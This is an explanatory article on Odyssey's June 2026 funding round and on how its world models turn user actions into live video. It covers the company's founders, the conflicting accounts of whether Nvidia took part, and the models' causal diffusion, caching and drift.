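# Odyssey's $310 million funding round of June 2026 and its world models

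## What is Odyssey, and what is a world model?

On 17 June 2026 Odyssey, an AI company less than three years old and based in Palo Alto, California, announced that it had raised $310 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion. Odyssey makes world models, which are AI systems that learn from video to predict how a scene will change next and how it will respond to actions. The investment firm Natural Capital led the round, and Amazon and several others joined it. Odyssey also announced a deal that day to rent computing power from Amazon's cloud business.

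### Two founders from self-driving cars

Oliver Cameron, the chief executive, got into self-driving in 2015 while working at Udacity, an online school for technical subjects, where he helped build a course on self-driving cars. A year later he started Voyage, which ran driverless cars in places with slow traffic, such as retirement communities. He sold Voyage to Cruise, a larger rival, and stayed there for two and a half years. Cameron told this story in an interview, Masters of Scale's *World Models*. The host, Rana el Kaliouby, owns a stake in Odyssey through a fund, so the questions are friendly. Jeff Hawke, the chief technology officer, has a doctorate in AI from Oxford and was a founding engineer at Wayve, another self-driving company.

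The idea they brought with them comes from a difficulty of driving. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, so a driver who waits to see whether the pedestrian at the kerb will step out decides too late. Cameron's industry split the task of driving among several models. A perception model identified the pedestrian in the camera images. A prediction model estimated where everyone in view would be five to seven seconds later. A planning model then chose a path through the traffic.

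The car also affects what happens in the scene. The pedestrian may cross if the car slows down, but will probably wait if it keeps its speed. A useful predictor therefore has to forecast what will happen if the car takes a particular action. Cameron (2026), in *Why We Must Build World Models*, calls such a predictor a narrow world model and sees no reason why the method should work only on roads.

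The company is betting on this, but the example of driving supports it only in part. Roads have lanes, rules and fairly few kinds of moving objects, and car companies have gathered enormous amounts of sensor data from them. Kitchens are far less orderly, and nobody has recorded them on the same scale.

Cameron has also turned against the way his old industry built its cars. 송 (2026), in *오디세이, 영상으로 학습한 월드모델 하나로 로봇팔·휴머노이드·자동차까지 움직인다*, reports his view that companies built them "completely wrong": they gave perception, prediction and planning to separate models and fitted those models to narrow domains with hand-written rules, and the cars still stop dead in odd situations. Hawke had worked on the alternative at Wayve, which trained cars to drive "end to end", meaning that one trained system does the whole job. In a conference talk that Air Street Press' *From driving the world to dreaming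 it* summarises, Hawke drew two lessons from those years. Simple models that learn everything from data nearly always win, and general models overtake specialised ones. (Air Street is an early investor in Odyssey.)

The two founders met for a ride around San Francisco in a driverless Cruise car and traded ideas for some months. They founded Odyssey in late 2023, according to Odyssey's *Build something magical with us*, and named it after the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Hawke remembers the first fundraising round as difficult because hardly any investors knew what a world model was.

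Odyssey's first market was entertainment. When the company raised $18 million in November 2024, Cameron (2024) wrote about reinventing film and gaming in *A new frontier for generative models*. Radiance Fields' *Odyssey Announces Generative World Model, Explorer* reported that an early model, Explorer, went to a select group of artists. By June 2026 the company also listed robotics, science, healthcare, education and defence as intended uses. Cameron says this breadth is deliberate, and that the winner in world models will be the company most willing to try every application. Young companies are usually advised to focus more narrowly, and Odyssey's approach leaves outsiders no single market in which to judge its progress.

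The company has offices in Palo Alto, London and Zurich, according to Odyssey's *Pioneer the next frontier in AI*. Its launch posts credit 17 people in May 2025 and 31 in April 2026, which suggests the team has grown. Many of the researchers came from Google DeepMind, Tesla, Waymo, Meta, Apple and Wayve.

### What a world model predicts

Someone watching a ball roll towards the edge of a table expects it to fall off and bounce, but not if a hand blocks its way. A world model makes this kind of prediction in pictures. Its input is the frames (still images) of the video so far, together with any action, such as the movement of the hand. Its output is the next frame, in which the ball is a little nearer the edge. The model then adds that frame to its input to predict the one after it, and repeats the process.

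Cameron (2025), in *Introducing Odyssey-1*, gives the technical definition: an "action-conditioned dynamics model". Dynamics here means the way a scene changes over time, and "action-conditioned" means that the prediction depends on what someone does. Written as a probability, the model estimates

*p*(next frame | frames so far, actions so far)

where the bar means "given". Since this is a spread of possibilities and not a single answer, two runs from the same starting frame can differ. In one the ball bounces left, in the other it bounces right.

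A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, has a similar form but works on text: *p*(next word | words so far). It can write that the ball fell off the table, but that sentence leaves out how fast the ball was going, where it landed and what it knocked over. Cameron argues for world models on the grounds that people write down only a little of what they see and do, so a model that learns from text misses the rest. In his example, a robot has to lift a cup of coffee, and the instruction "pick up the cup" doesn't say that the cup has no lid.

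It is unclear how much the loss matters in practice. Cameron told el Kaliouby that Odyssey still has to prove that a world model will do such jobs better. He also acknowledges that many people think language models have already learned a good model of the world from text.

Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo do produce pictures, but they generate all the frames of a clip together, modeling *p*(all frames | prompt). If a user asks for a ball rolling off a table, the generator returns a few seconds of video in which the ball falls, and the user cannot put a hand in the way halfway through. Cameron (2026) points out in *Introducing Odyssey-2 Max* that, to allow that, the later frames would have to depend on actions the user has not yet taken. A world model uses only the past to generate each frame, so it can take in a new action at every frame.

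News reports often go further than this definition. Dotson (2026), in *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*, describes world models as systems that build an internal representation of reality, including physics, causality and time. This may prove accurate for the best models, but the definition requires only a good guess at the next frame. A model might predict how a ball falls well without representing anything like a law of gravity. Only tests can settle how much physics a given model has learned.

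Companies also use the term for different products. Hawke reserves it for models that predict what happens next, given an action. He calls models of how a scene looks and how its parts fit together "spatial intelligence", which is what the rival company World Labs pitches. He would use "behaviour models" for those that decide what a car or robot should do. Other companies and journalists use "world model" more loosely.

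### From learned simulators to interactive video

The idea is older than the companies, and Hawke traces Odyssey's sense of the term to model-based reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent improves by trial and error. In the model-based kind, a second program learns to simulate how the agent's surroundings respond to each move, so the agent can try moves in the simulator before making them for real. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave this simulator its present name in their 2018 paper "World Models". For some years, such simulators mostly covered small, simple settings.

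In 2024, companies began to build world models that a person could play with. The first well-known ones imitated video games. Oasis, from the Israeli company Decart, was trained on *Minecraft*, and Microsoft's WHAMM was trained on *Quake*. Games are easier to imitate because the pictures are plain and the player has only a few possible moves. A researcher at Decart told Fortune (2026) that the main breakthrough was generating video fast enough to react to the user in real time.

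Google DeepMind's Genie 3, released in 2025, went beyond a single game. It generates a scene from a text prompt, which a user can move through at 24 frames per second and which stays consistent for several minutes, according to the abstract of *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, a talk at NeurIPS, a major AI research conference. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a driving simulator built on Genie 3 in *The Waymo World Model*, bringing the idea back to the industry that Cameron and Hawke had left. Hawke says investors' attitude changed around November 2025, and el Kaliouby puts investment in world models in the first half of 2026 at more than $3 billion.

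### Odyssey's releases

Odyssey brought out its main models over seventeen months, with the funding round falling in the last third of that period.

- May 2025: Odyssey-1 let users move through generated video for five minutes or more, an experience that Cameron compared to "a glitchy dream".
- October 2025: Odyssey-2 let users change the video by typing while it played, as Cameron (2025), in *Introducing Odyssey-2*, explained.
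- January 2026: Odyssey-2 Pro was the first model that outside developers could build into their own software, and Cameron (2026), in *The GPT-2 Moment for World Models Is Here*, invited them to find uses for it.
- April 2026: Odyssey-2 Max, about three times the size of Pro, went to selected partners and was the company's main model when the round closed.
- May 2026: Starchild-1 generated sound and pictures together.
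- By mid-June 2026: Agora-1 put several users into one generated scene, and PROWL, a training method, used an agent to hunt for a world model's mistakes.
- October 2026: Odyssey-3 came out as a research preview that, according to the company, can control robots, cars and drones, as Popa (2026), in *Odyssey-3 world model controls robots, cars and drones from one base*, reported.

The founders measure this progress against the history of language models. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, wrote passable text that few people had a use for, but companies built products on its 2020 successor, GPT-3. Cameron said in January 2026 that world models had reached the GPT-2 stage, Hawke still placed them there in June, and the company said the new money was for reaching the GPT-3 stage. The comparison flatters Odyssey a little, since it assumes that world models will improve as language models did. Cameron's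 test for reaching the GPT-3 stage is a single model good enough to handle cars, drones and robots, and also to make up a game or teach a child the alphabet.

### What the funding terms mean

Young companies usually raise money in rounds, selling new shares each time. A small "seed" round pays for the first staff and experiments. The larger rounds that follow are named by letter, so a Series B is normally the second large sale of shares. The letters have no fixed meaning, and observers disagree about the stage of Odyssey's Series B. Dotson calls it early-stage funding, while InvestGame's *Odyssey* (2026) classes it as later-stage investment. At $310 million, it is about 17 times as large as the company's Series A, which raised $18 million in November 2024.

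A company's valuation is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares. The pre-money valuation excludes the cash raised in the round, and the post-money valuation includes it. Odyssey announced a valuation of $1.45 billion but didn't specify which kind. InvestGame describes it as post-money, which would mean investors valued the existing business at $1.14 billion and added $310 million. If all of that money bought new shares, the investors received about 21% of the company (310/1,450). If $1.45 billion was instead the pre-money valuation, they received about 18%.

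Neither number is a price at which anyone could sell the whole company. The calculation gives the founders' and employees' ordinary shares the same value as the investors' shares, but investors in such rounds usually get extra rights, such as taking their money out first if the company is sold cheaply.

Some of the money came from venture arms, the units through which large companies buy stakes in young ones. These included AMD Ventures, which belongs to the chipmaker AMD, and GV, formerly Google Ventures. An ordinary venture fund makes money when the shares it holds rise in value, but the parent of a venture arm may also have other reasons to invest, such as winning a customer for its chips or getting an early look at a technology it might need.

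## Who invested in June 2026, and was Nvidia among them?

Odyssey named six investors in its press release of 17 June 2026. Natural Capital led the round, and the other five were Amazon, AMD Ventures, GV, the Swedish investment firm EQT, and In-Q-Tel (IQT), which finds technology for US intelligence agencies. Odyssey also mentioned "others" without naming them. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is not on the list, but some news outlets reported that its venture arm had taken part.

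The lead investor in a round normally negotiates the price with the company, and the others then buy on the same terms. Jay Zaveri, a general partner at Natural Capital, called the deal the firm's largest investment to date but gave no figure, and no other investor has published one. Odyssey has not disclosed what rights came with the shares, whether any investor got a board seat, or whether all of the $310 million was cash. Cloud companies sometimes pay for part of a stake with credits for their computing services. Amazon signed a cloud deal with Odyssey at the same time, so this is possible here, though nobody has reported it.

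Amazon appears to have invested directly. *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026), a Financial Times story republished by The Irish Times, reports that Amazon itself contributed, whereas Nvidia and AMD did so through their "investment arms". Amazon has venture units, such as the Alexa Fund, but no account of the round mentions them. However, the names in these accounts are only a rough guide to which entity invested. Odyssey lists AMD Ventures as an investor, while a notice by Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised the chipmaker on the deal, lists AMD. The legal name of the Amazon entity that bought the shares is not public.

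### How much of the company they bought

Odyssey's release does not say whether the $1.45 billion valuation includes the new money. The Financial Times reported that it does, and InvestGame agrees. No account of the round calls the figure pre-money. A post-money valuation of $1.45 billion puts the existing business at $1.14 billion and the new investors' share at 21.4%.

At that price, each $10 million bought about 0.7% of Odyssey, and a $50 million investment would have bought about 3.4%. This assumes that the whole $310 million went on new shares. In some rounds, part of the money goes to founders or employees selling shares they already own, rather than to the company, and the new investors' percentage has to be calculated differently. Odyssey has not said whether there were any such sales.

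### Which investors were new?

In the same release, Odyssey listed six people as existing investors. Two come from the founders' old industry, self-driving vehicles. Kyle Vogt founded Cruise, which bought Cameron's company Voyage, and Qasar Younis runs Applied Intuition, which makes software for self-driving vehicles. The others are Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist; Elad Gil, a well-known start-up investor; Garry Tan, who heads the start-up programme Y Combinator; and Guillermo Rauch, who founded the software company Vercel.

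Kalita wrote for Reuters that Dean and Tan took part in the June round, and the Financial Times counted Dean and Gil among the participants. In February, *Odyssey Announces Investment from NVentures and Samsung Next* (Cameron, 2026) had already listed all three as investors, along with Rauch and Vogt.

It is harder to say whether they bought more shares in June. Dotson writes that existing investors "also joined the round", which would mean that they did. InvestGame's phrase is that they "maintained their positions", and that has two possible meanings. They may simply have kept the shares they had. In that case their percentages shrank, because the company issued new shares to other people. Someone with 1% before the round would have about 0.79% after it:

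1% × 1,140 / 1,450 = 0.79%

The existing investors may instead have bought enough new shares to keep their percentages the same. An investor with 1% would have paid 1% of the round, or $3.1 million, to do so. Odyssey says the new investors "join" the existing ones, which could mean either.

Odyssey listed GV and EQT among the investors who "join" its existing ones, but both had owned shares since 2024. The other four named participants, Natural Capital, Amazon, AMD Ventures and In-Q-Tel, have no known earlier investment in the company.

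### The money raised before June

Air Street Capital was Odyssey's first outside investor, backing its seed round in late 2023, according to Air Street Press' *Odyssey raises $310M Series B for world models*. InvestGame dates that round to July 2024 and puts it at $9 million, with GV and the venture firm DCVC also investing. The two dates are probably compatible, since young companies often collect seed money over several months and announce it later. EQT led the $18 million Series A in November 2024, and GV and Air Street invested again. The June 2026 round was more than eleven times the $27 million Odyssey was known to have raised before.

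On 12 February 2026, a few weeks after Odyssey-2 Pro opened to outside developers, Cameron announced a third investment in Odyssey, from Nvidia's venture arm, NVentures, and Samsung Next. He wanted to use the money to make simulations longer, better in quality and more interactive. Andy Duong, an investment director at Samsung Next, said the new model showed early signs of teaching AI about cause and effect.

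Cameron did not say how much NVentures and Samsung Next had invested or in which round. The Next Web's *Odyssey took Nvidia's money* (2026) places the investment in the Series A. Odyssey had announced that round fifteen months earlier, so if that is right, the company must have reopened it and sold more shares. The two investors may instead have paid for a right to receive shares at the next round, at a price that depended on that round. Young companies often raise money this way between rounds because they don't have to agree on a valuation.

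InvestGame puts Odyssey's disclosed funding at $337 million over three rounds of $9 million, $18 million and $310 million, with no separate entry for February. If the February money turned into Series B shares and Odyssey counted it in the $310 million, $337 million is the full amount. Otherwise the company has raised more. The Next Web also leaves the February money out of its figure for earlier funding, about $27 million, even though its article is largely about Nvidia's investment.

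### The conflicting accounts of Nvidia

Nvidia had backed Odyssey before June, but reports disagree on whether it did so again. The reports that it did all rely on the Financial Times, which said Nvidia's venture arm joined the round. The Irish Times reprinted that story, and The Decoder's *Amazon, Nvidia, and AMD bet $310 million on AI startup* credits the Financial Times for the claim. The Decoder's article also describes the deal carelessly, attributing the whole $310 million to the three companies in its headline and never mentioning Natural Capital.

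The Next Web reached the opposite conclusion, writing that Nvidia was "nowhere in the Series B" and presenting the round as part of a wider search for alternatives to Nvidia's chips. But the article cites no statement from Odyssey or Nvidia that NVentures had stayed out, and seems to infer this from the published list of investors. The list is weak evidence because it ends with "and others", and the release also omits Air Street, DCVC and Samsung Next, which had all invested in Odyssey at some point.

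Reuters, SiliconANGLE (where Dotson's report appeared) and InvestGame also left Nvidia out, but their lists closely follow Odyssey's. Air Street's list is slightly stronger evidence because an early shareholder may well know who else bought shares, but it too ends with "and others".

The most useful evidence is an earlier version of Odyssey's announcement. *Our $325M Fundraise to Accelerate World Simulation* (Cameron, 2026) put the round at $325 million, at the same valuation of $1.45 billion, and named Nvidia and an investor called Axiom as participants. The page is dated 8 June, but a copy existed by 28 May, so Cameron must have prepared it before the deal became public. He listed Dean, Gil and the other existing investors separately, so he is unlikely to have included Nvidia only because it already owned a stake.

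The table compares that draft with the final release.

| Investor | Known earlier investment | Named in the draft | Named in the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Capital | None | Yes, as lead | Yes, as lead |
| Amazon | None | Yes | Yes |
| AMD or AMD Ventures | None | Yes | Yes |
| In-Q-Tel | None | Yes | Yes |
| GV | Seed and Series A | Yes | Yes |
| EQT | Series A | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia or NVentures | February 2026 | Yes | No |
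| Axiom | None | Yes | No |
| Samsung Next | February 2026 | No | No |
| Air Street Capital | Seed and Series A | No | No |
| DCVC | Seed | No | No |

Latham & Watkins's August notice used almost the same text as Cameron's draft, including a line about researchers from OpenAI and other laboratories who had invested. It gave the sum as $310 million, and the only names missing were Nvidia and Axiom. Their omission doesn't look like an edit for length.

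The simplest explanation is that Nvidia and Axiom withdrew, or had not signed in time, which reduced the round by $15 million. The valuation doesn't quite fit this, because at the same share price, raising $310 million instead of $325 million would have lowered it from $1.45 billion to $1.435 billion. Odyssey could have rounded that up, or agreed a slightly higher share price with the remaining investors.

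Another possible explanation is that the $15 million had arrived in February. If Cameron first counted that money as part of the Series B and later decided to announce only the new cash, the total would fall and the valuation would stay the same. This would also explain why Nvidia's name was dropped. But it does not explain Axiom, which had no part in the February announcement, and a draft that counted the February money would probably have named Samsung Next too.

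It is also possible that NVentures bought shares in June and is one of the unnamed "others". Odyssey announced a partnership built around Amazon's chips on the same day, and either side might have preferred to leave a competing chipmaker out of the release. But AMD also makes competing chips, and Odyssey named AMD Ventures in the headline material. If NVentures did invest in June, the missing $15 million would need another explanation.

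The Financial Times story is evidence against a simple withdrawal. It came out on the day of the announcement and gave the final sum of $310 million, so its reporters were not just copying the May draft. But they also listed Dean and Gil as participants, when Odyssey had described both as existing investors, and they may have made the same mistake with NVentures.

Nvidia has been an investor in Odyssey since February 2026, and in late May Odyssey was preparing to name it as a participant in the Series B. It is unclear whether NVentures invested new money in June. The draft and the Financial Times together make it somewhat more likely than not that the round included Nvidia's money, perhaps only as the February investment under a new label. The Next Web's "nowhere" is too strong. There is no sign that NVentures sold its existing stake, and sitting out the June round would only have reduced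 its percentage. The Next Web itself concedes that the deal is "diversification, not a divorce".

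## How does the model generate a scene that responds to its user?

Odyssey-2 Max, the company's main model when the round closed, generates video in small pieces. Cameron's launch post gives each part of the design only a line or two, but other researchers' papers on similar models explain in detail how such parts normally work. Odyssey's versions may differ.

### One step, from the user's action to the picture

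Suppose a ball is rolling towards the edge of a table in the generated scene, and the user types "a hand blocks the ball". The model produces the next piece of video like this:

1. The model already holds the earlier frames as latents. A separate network, the encoder, compressed the opening picture into numbers, and the model produced the later latents itself. It cuts each latent into patches and turns every patch into a list of numbers called a token, a common arrangement that *WAM-Cache* (2026), a paper on robot control, describes.
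2. Another network turns the typed sentence into numbers. A key press or a joystick movement can take the same form, which is why Max can accept any kind of action, according to Cameron.
3. The model fills the next latent with random noise and removes the noise in a few passes. The past latents and the user's action steer each pass, so the result shows a hand starting to reach across the table.
4. A decoder turns the finished latent into pixels, and the server sends them to the user's screen.
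5. The model adds the new latent to its memory and starts on the next one.

Working on latents requires much less computation than working on full pictures. A 1280 by 720 pixel picture contains about 2.8 million colour values, and a latent is typically dozens of times smaller. The decoded picture is only for the viewer, so a program that needed only the prediction could skip the fourth step.

Secondary reports give the time per frame as either 40 or 50 milliseconds. Both figures come from Odyssey, but for different models. In May 2025, Cameron said Odyssey-1 took at best 40 milliseconds to go from a key press to a new picture. For Odyssey-2, Cameron gave 50 milliseconds per frame, or 20 frames a second. The post on Max says only that it runs in real time, so the calculations below use Odyssey-2's 20 frames a second.

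However, the user may not be able to change the scene at every frame. Max takes in a new action once per latent. Cameron doesn't say how many frames a latent covers, but in many video models it is about four. If that is also true of Max, the user can change the scene about five times a second rather than twenty.

### Why a generator of whole clips cannot take a new action

Call the frames x₁ to xₙ and the user's actions a₁ to aₙ. The rules of probability allow anyone to split the probability of a whole video into one factor per frame. In the most general version, each factor depends on the earlier frames and on all the actions, including later ones. A causal model leaves the later actions out:

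*p*(x₁, …, xₙ | a₁, …, aₙ) = *p*(x₁ | a₁) × *p*(x₂ | x₁, a₁, a₂) × … × *p*(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, a₁, …, aₙ)

or, more briefly, the product over *t* of *p*(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, a₁, …, aₜ).

A causal model loses some information by leaving out whatever comes later. In a recording of a drive, hard braking at the fifth second suggests that something was wrong at the fourth, and a model with access to the whole recording can use that clue to draw the fourth second better. A causal model can't, but it can finish frame xₜ as soon as the user has chosen aₜ.

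A generator of whole clips instead fills every frame with noise and cleans up all the frames together, with each frame influencing all the others. Researchers call this "bidirectional" because information flows from later frames to earlier ones as well as forwards. In a five-second clip of 100 frames, the generator cannot finish frame 1 before frame 100, and frame 100 depends on the last action, a₁₀₀, so the generator needs that action before it can show the first frame. If the user wants to do something different at frame 60, the generator must discard the rest of the clip and generate it again.

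Someone could make a bidirectional model partly interactive by asking it for short clips and accepting new instructions between them, but speed is an obstacle. When Odyssey-2 came out, Cameron wrote that most bidirectional models took one to two minutes to make five seconds of video, which is 12 to 24 times too slow for live use. Causal models can also generate frames jointly. If a latent covers four frames, the model generates those four together and is causal only from one latent to the next.

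In the post on Max, Cameron also counts the models of Runway, a maker of AI video tools, as bidirectional, which is too broad. *Coherent, Interactive Worlds*, an article about Runway's GWM-1 models, describes them as autoregressive and able to respond to the user as the video plays. Odyssey-2 itself began as a bidirectional video model, and further training made it causal.

### From noise to a new latent

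The network that removes the noise is a diffusion transformer. Diffusion methods generate pictures by starting from noise, and a transformer is the type of network behind language models. Max was trained to remove noise with a method called flow matching.

During training, the correct next latent x is known, because it comes from real video. The training program draws random noise ε of the same size and mixes the two:

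z = (1 − s) ε + s x

Here s runs from 0 to 1. At s = 0 the mixture is pure noise, at s = 1 it is the real latent, and in between it moves along a straight line. The velocity along that line, meaning the change in z as s increases, is always x − ε. The network receives the mixture z, the value of s and the context c (the past latents and the actions), and has to predict this velocity. The training program then adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error:

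loss = average of ‖v(z, s, c) − (x − ε)‖²

If one number in the real latent is 0.8 and the noise for it is −0.4, the right velocity is 1.2. A network that predicts 1.0 has an error of 0.2 and a loss of 0.04.

To generate a new latent, the model starts from fresh noise, predicts a velocity, takes a small step in that direction, and predicts again. It needs more than one step, even though the training paths are straight, because many futures are possible from the same starting point and the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average.

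A toy case with a single number makes this visible. Let −1 stand for a ball that bounces left and +1 for one that bounces right, and let both be equally likely. The noise happens to be 0.3. A perfectly trained network first points towards 0, the average of the two outcomes, and its later predictions depend on where the value has moved since. (For noise with a standard deviation of 1, the ideal velocity is [tanh(sz/(1 − s)²) − z]/(1 − s).)

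| Steps | Value after each step | What the picture would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | A blur between left and right |
| 2 | 0.15, 0.29 | Still mostly a blur |
| 4 | 0.23, 0.18, 0.27, 1.00 | A ball bouncing right |

With noise of −0.3, the four steps would end at −1, and the ball would bounce left. The random starting noise therefore determines which outcome the model generates, but only if the model takes enough steps to reach it. A real latent has thousands of numbers and far more than two possible outcomes, and generating one takes more than four steps.

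Those steps take time. If a model made 50 passes in 50 milliseconds, each could last only one millisecond, leaving no time for decoding. Odyssey addresses this with distillation, training a fast "student" model to reproduce the results of a slow "teacher". The student learns to produce almost directly what the teacher would produce after many small steps.

*Incantation* (2026), a paper on video worlds that users steer with written instructions, shows how this can work. Its teacher model used both past and future frames and needed 50 steps per frame. The researchers copied the teacher to make a student, limited the student to past frames, and trained it to match the teacher's velocities. A second round of distillation cut the 50 steps to 2. Cameron says only that Max also needs "a small number" of steps.

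Distillation can also reduce variety. A student model that always makes the ball bounce to the right produces convincing video but gets the probabilities wrong, which matters if an engineer uses the simulator to find out what else could happen. Cameron's published scores for Max cover physics, consistency, smoothness and image quality, but not variety.

### How the model uses earlier frames

To draw the ball in the right place, the model uses attention, the central operation of a transformer, to determine where the ball was and how fast it was moving. The model computes three lists of numbers from each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens, and the better the match, the more of the other token's value it mixes in. A patch at the edge of the ball might match patches of the ball from the last few frames, and their values would carry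 information about the ball's speed.

Max's attention is causal, so a token can draw on current and earlier frames, but not later ones. It also has what Cameron calls "local and global context", meaning fine detail from nearby frames and a longer view that keeps the scene coherent. Cameron doesn't explain how Max divides its attention between the two, but some made-up numbers show why a division is useful. Two minutes at 20 frames a second is 2,400 frames. If each had 1,000 tokens, every new token would be compared with 2.4 million old ones in every layer and every pass. If the model instead used all of the last 40 frames and only one in 60 of the older ones, it would use about 80 frames, reducing the work by a factor of about 30.

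The model also avoids repeating calculations. It stores the keys and values of past tokens in a KV cache and reuses them when it generates the next latent. This works because the model is causal, meaning that earlier frames don't depend on later ones, so their keys and values never change. In a bidirectional model, each new frame would change the keys and values of all the earlier frames, and the cache would be out of date.

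*Causal-rCM* (2026), which sets out an open method for building such models, describes how the cache works. While the model is removing noise from a new chunk of video, it can read the cache but not write to it. In the standard version, the model adds a chunk's keys and values only once the chunk is finished, so the cache holds nothing from half-finished pictures.

This kind of cache gets very large. A model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) could plausibly have 40 layers and use 5,120 numbers per token. The keys and values of one token would then take up about 0.8 megabytes. At 1,000 tokens per frame, two minutes of video would need about 2 terabytes, roughly ten times the memory of one Nvidia B200, the chip Odyssey used to train Max.

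The usual solution is a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent frames, but the model then has no record of what it showed earlier. *WorldKV* (2026) tests this with Matrix-Game-2.0, an interactive video model trained only on short clips. The model could return to an earlier viewpoint and draw the same scene again when it had its entire cache, but not when it used a sliding window. The paper's method moves older parts of the cache into storage, brings them back when the user returns to the same place, and compresses near-duplicate data from neighbouring frames.

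Odyssey calls Max's cache "proprietary" and says it allows both live generation and training on sequences up to 20 times longer than earlier work. The launch post doesn't name the earlier work, so it is hard to judge how impressive this is. *Causal-rCM* saves memory by not tracing errors back through the stored chunks during training, whereas Odyssey says it traces them through the whole sequence. That would let training use a mistake in a late frame to correct how the model handled a much earlier one.

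Some scenes require more than a memory of what was on screen. In *The Dawn of a World Simulator*, Cameron (2025) gives the example of someone who starts running a bath, leaves the room for several minutes and comes back. The water has risen, though no frame shows it. Retrieving the old frames, as *WorldKV* does, would give the model a view of a nearly empty bath, but it would still have to work out how much water had run in since. Cameron suggests either building a separate mechanism to track such changes or training the model on sequences so long that it has to learn to track them itself. Odyssey has mainly chosen to train on long sequences for its general models.

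### Drift

A model can learn from real frames in training, but in use it soon depends on frames it generated itself, which contain small errors. The next prediction starts from these errors and may enlarge them. If an error grows by a fixed percentage with every frame, then after *n* frames it is (1 + growth rate)ⁿ times its original size, and *n* reaches 2,400 in two minutes.

| Change in the error per frame | Size after two minutes | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
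|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 0.1% | 0.09 times | Never |
| Grows by 0.1% | 11 times | About 6 minutes |
| Grows by 1% | Over 20 billion times | About 35 seconds |

An error on a screen can't actually grow by a factor of 20 billion, because colours have a maximum brightness, and the picture would turn to nonsense long before then. But the table shows how sensitive a long rollout is to the rate at which errors grow. A viewer couldn't tell growth of 0.1% from growth of 1% in a single frame, but over two minutes the difference determines whether there is still a scene. An error that shrinks even slightly is harmless, so the goal is a model that corrects a slightly wrong picture towards a plausible one.

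The calculation is optimistic in assuming a constant growth rate. As errors build up, the frames look less like anything in the training data, and the model's predictions get worse. Language models have less trouble with this because, as Cameron noted when Odyssey-1 was released, text has a much smaller range of possible states. A language model picks each word from a fixed list, so a slightly uncertain calculation usually still produces a normal word. Some video models also choose from a fixed list of picture codes. Max doesn't, because such a list limits picture quality, so its small errors are not rounded away.

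Drift means that the generated scene stops being plausible. A scene can differ from a real recording without drifting. If a ball bounces left in the recording and right in the scene, both may be realistic. Air Street Press lists several ways a world model can fail: a waterfall freezes, objects suddenly change shape as the camera moves, or the scene collapses after an abrupt change.

Cameron believes that drift helps the models learn physics. A model that predicts motion poorly soon produces incoherent video in a long rollout, so training for stability should force it to learn how things move. This is probably partly right, but a model can also stay stable by generating less motion. If it freezes a waterfall, for example, the physics is wrong but the next frame is easy to predict. Long, stable video is therefore weak evidence of good physics unless someone also checks that things keep moving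 as they should.

Odyssey rates Max as stable for 120 seconds or more, compared with five minutes or more for Odyssey-1. Max has to stay stable in scenes of every kind, while Odyssey-1 achieved its longer duration by specialising in a small set of places, which Cameron acknowledged made it somewhat less general.

### In what sense is the scene 3D?

Odyssey's model sends out a series of flat pictures. At the conference talk that Air Street Press summarised, Hawke called the product an interactive stream of pixels. Journalists often describe the output as three-dimensional instead. ETCentric's 2025 article *Odyssey’s AI World Modeling Engine Streams Interactive 3D* does so in its title, and Darth Sahara (2026), in *Odyssey-3 генерирует физику в реальном времени*, writes that the newest model builds an interactive three-dimensional environment.

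The pictures behave as if they showed a solid scene. When the camera moves sideways, near objects shift more than distant ones, and a table hides whatever is behind it. The model has learned these regularities from video. Its internal numbers may even contain something like a map of the scene, but the user cannot use that map to look up the distance from the ball to the edge of the table.

In an explicit 3D scene, the program stores the objects themselves. Video games, for example, store surfaces as triangles, with coordinates for each corner. *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, by Wang, Chou and colleagues, applies this idea to a learned world model for two-armed robots. The model predicts how particles in space will move, and can show the result from any camera at more than 50 frames a second on a single RTX 5090 graphics card. Two camera views always show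 a piece of cloth in the same position because both are drawn from the same particles. A robot with cameras on its head and wrist needs its views to match in this way.

A video model has to rely on its memory of earlier frames to keep a scene consistent. If the user turns away from a bookshelf and back again, the shelf stays the same only if the model can still retrieve the earlier frames and copies them correctly, as Matrix-Game-2.0 did with its full cache. Once those frames are no longer in memory, the model generates a new bookshelf.

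Odyssey's founders originally wanted to train models that would generate explicit 3D worlds from scratch, using data from several kinds of sensor, as Cameron wrote in November 2024. They gave up some precision when they moved to video, but they gained much more training material and a wider range of subjects. For example, Cameron describes how a model can infer a wave's slope and speed from earlier frames, then show the crest moving forward, the foam drifting and the wave bending around a rock. Storing every drop as geometry would take a great deal of computing resources.

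Explicit geometry doesn't guarantee correct physics, either. It keeps the views consistent with each other, but the model still has to predict how the objects move. Wang and colleagues warn users of their demo that cloth will look strange if they push the robot's arms into positions the training data doesn't cover.

### Starchild-1: sound and picture together

Max generates silent video. One could add sound afterwards with a second model, but then the sound could never affect the picture: a phone might ring without anyone in the scene turning round. Starchild-1 predicts both at once. With yₜ for the sound at time *t*, it estimates

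*p*(xₜ, yₜ | earlier pictures and sounds, actions so far)

so that a ring in one moment can lead to a turned head in the next. Users can steer it with text, speech or other actions while it runs.

*Introducing Starchild-1* (Cameron, 2026) describes two difficulties, the first of which is that sound and video run at very different rates. Video needs about 20 frames a second, while recorded sound consists of tens of thousands of measurements a second. Even after compression, the two rarely divide into pieces of equal length. Starchild-1 therefore has an "asynchronous" KV cache, in which the memory for sound and the memory for video don't have to advance together. According to Air Street, each stream runs on its own clock while the model keeps them synchronised.

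The other difficulty is a new form of drift. Suppose the model generates the thud of the ball a fraction of a second before the ball reaches the floor. The thud is now part of the past. In all the videos the model learned from, a thud meant that the ball had landed, so the model may make the ball bounce in mid-air. Cameron reports that errors in one stream can quickly destabilise the other during long rollouts, and that Odyssey developed a way of adapting the model to them.

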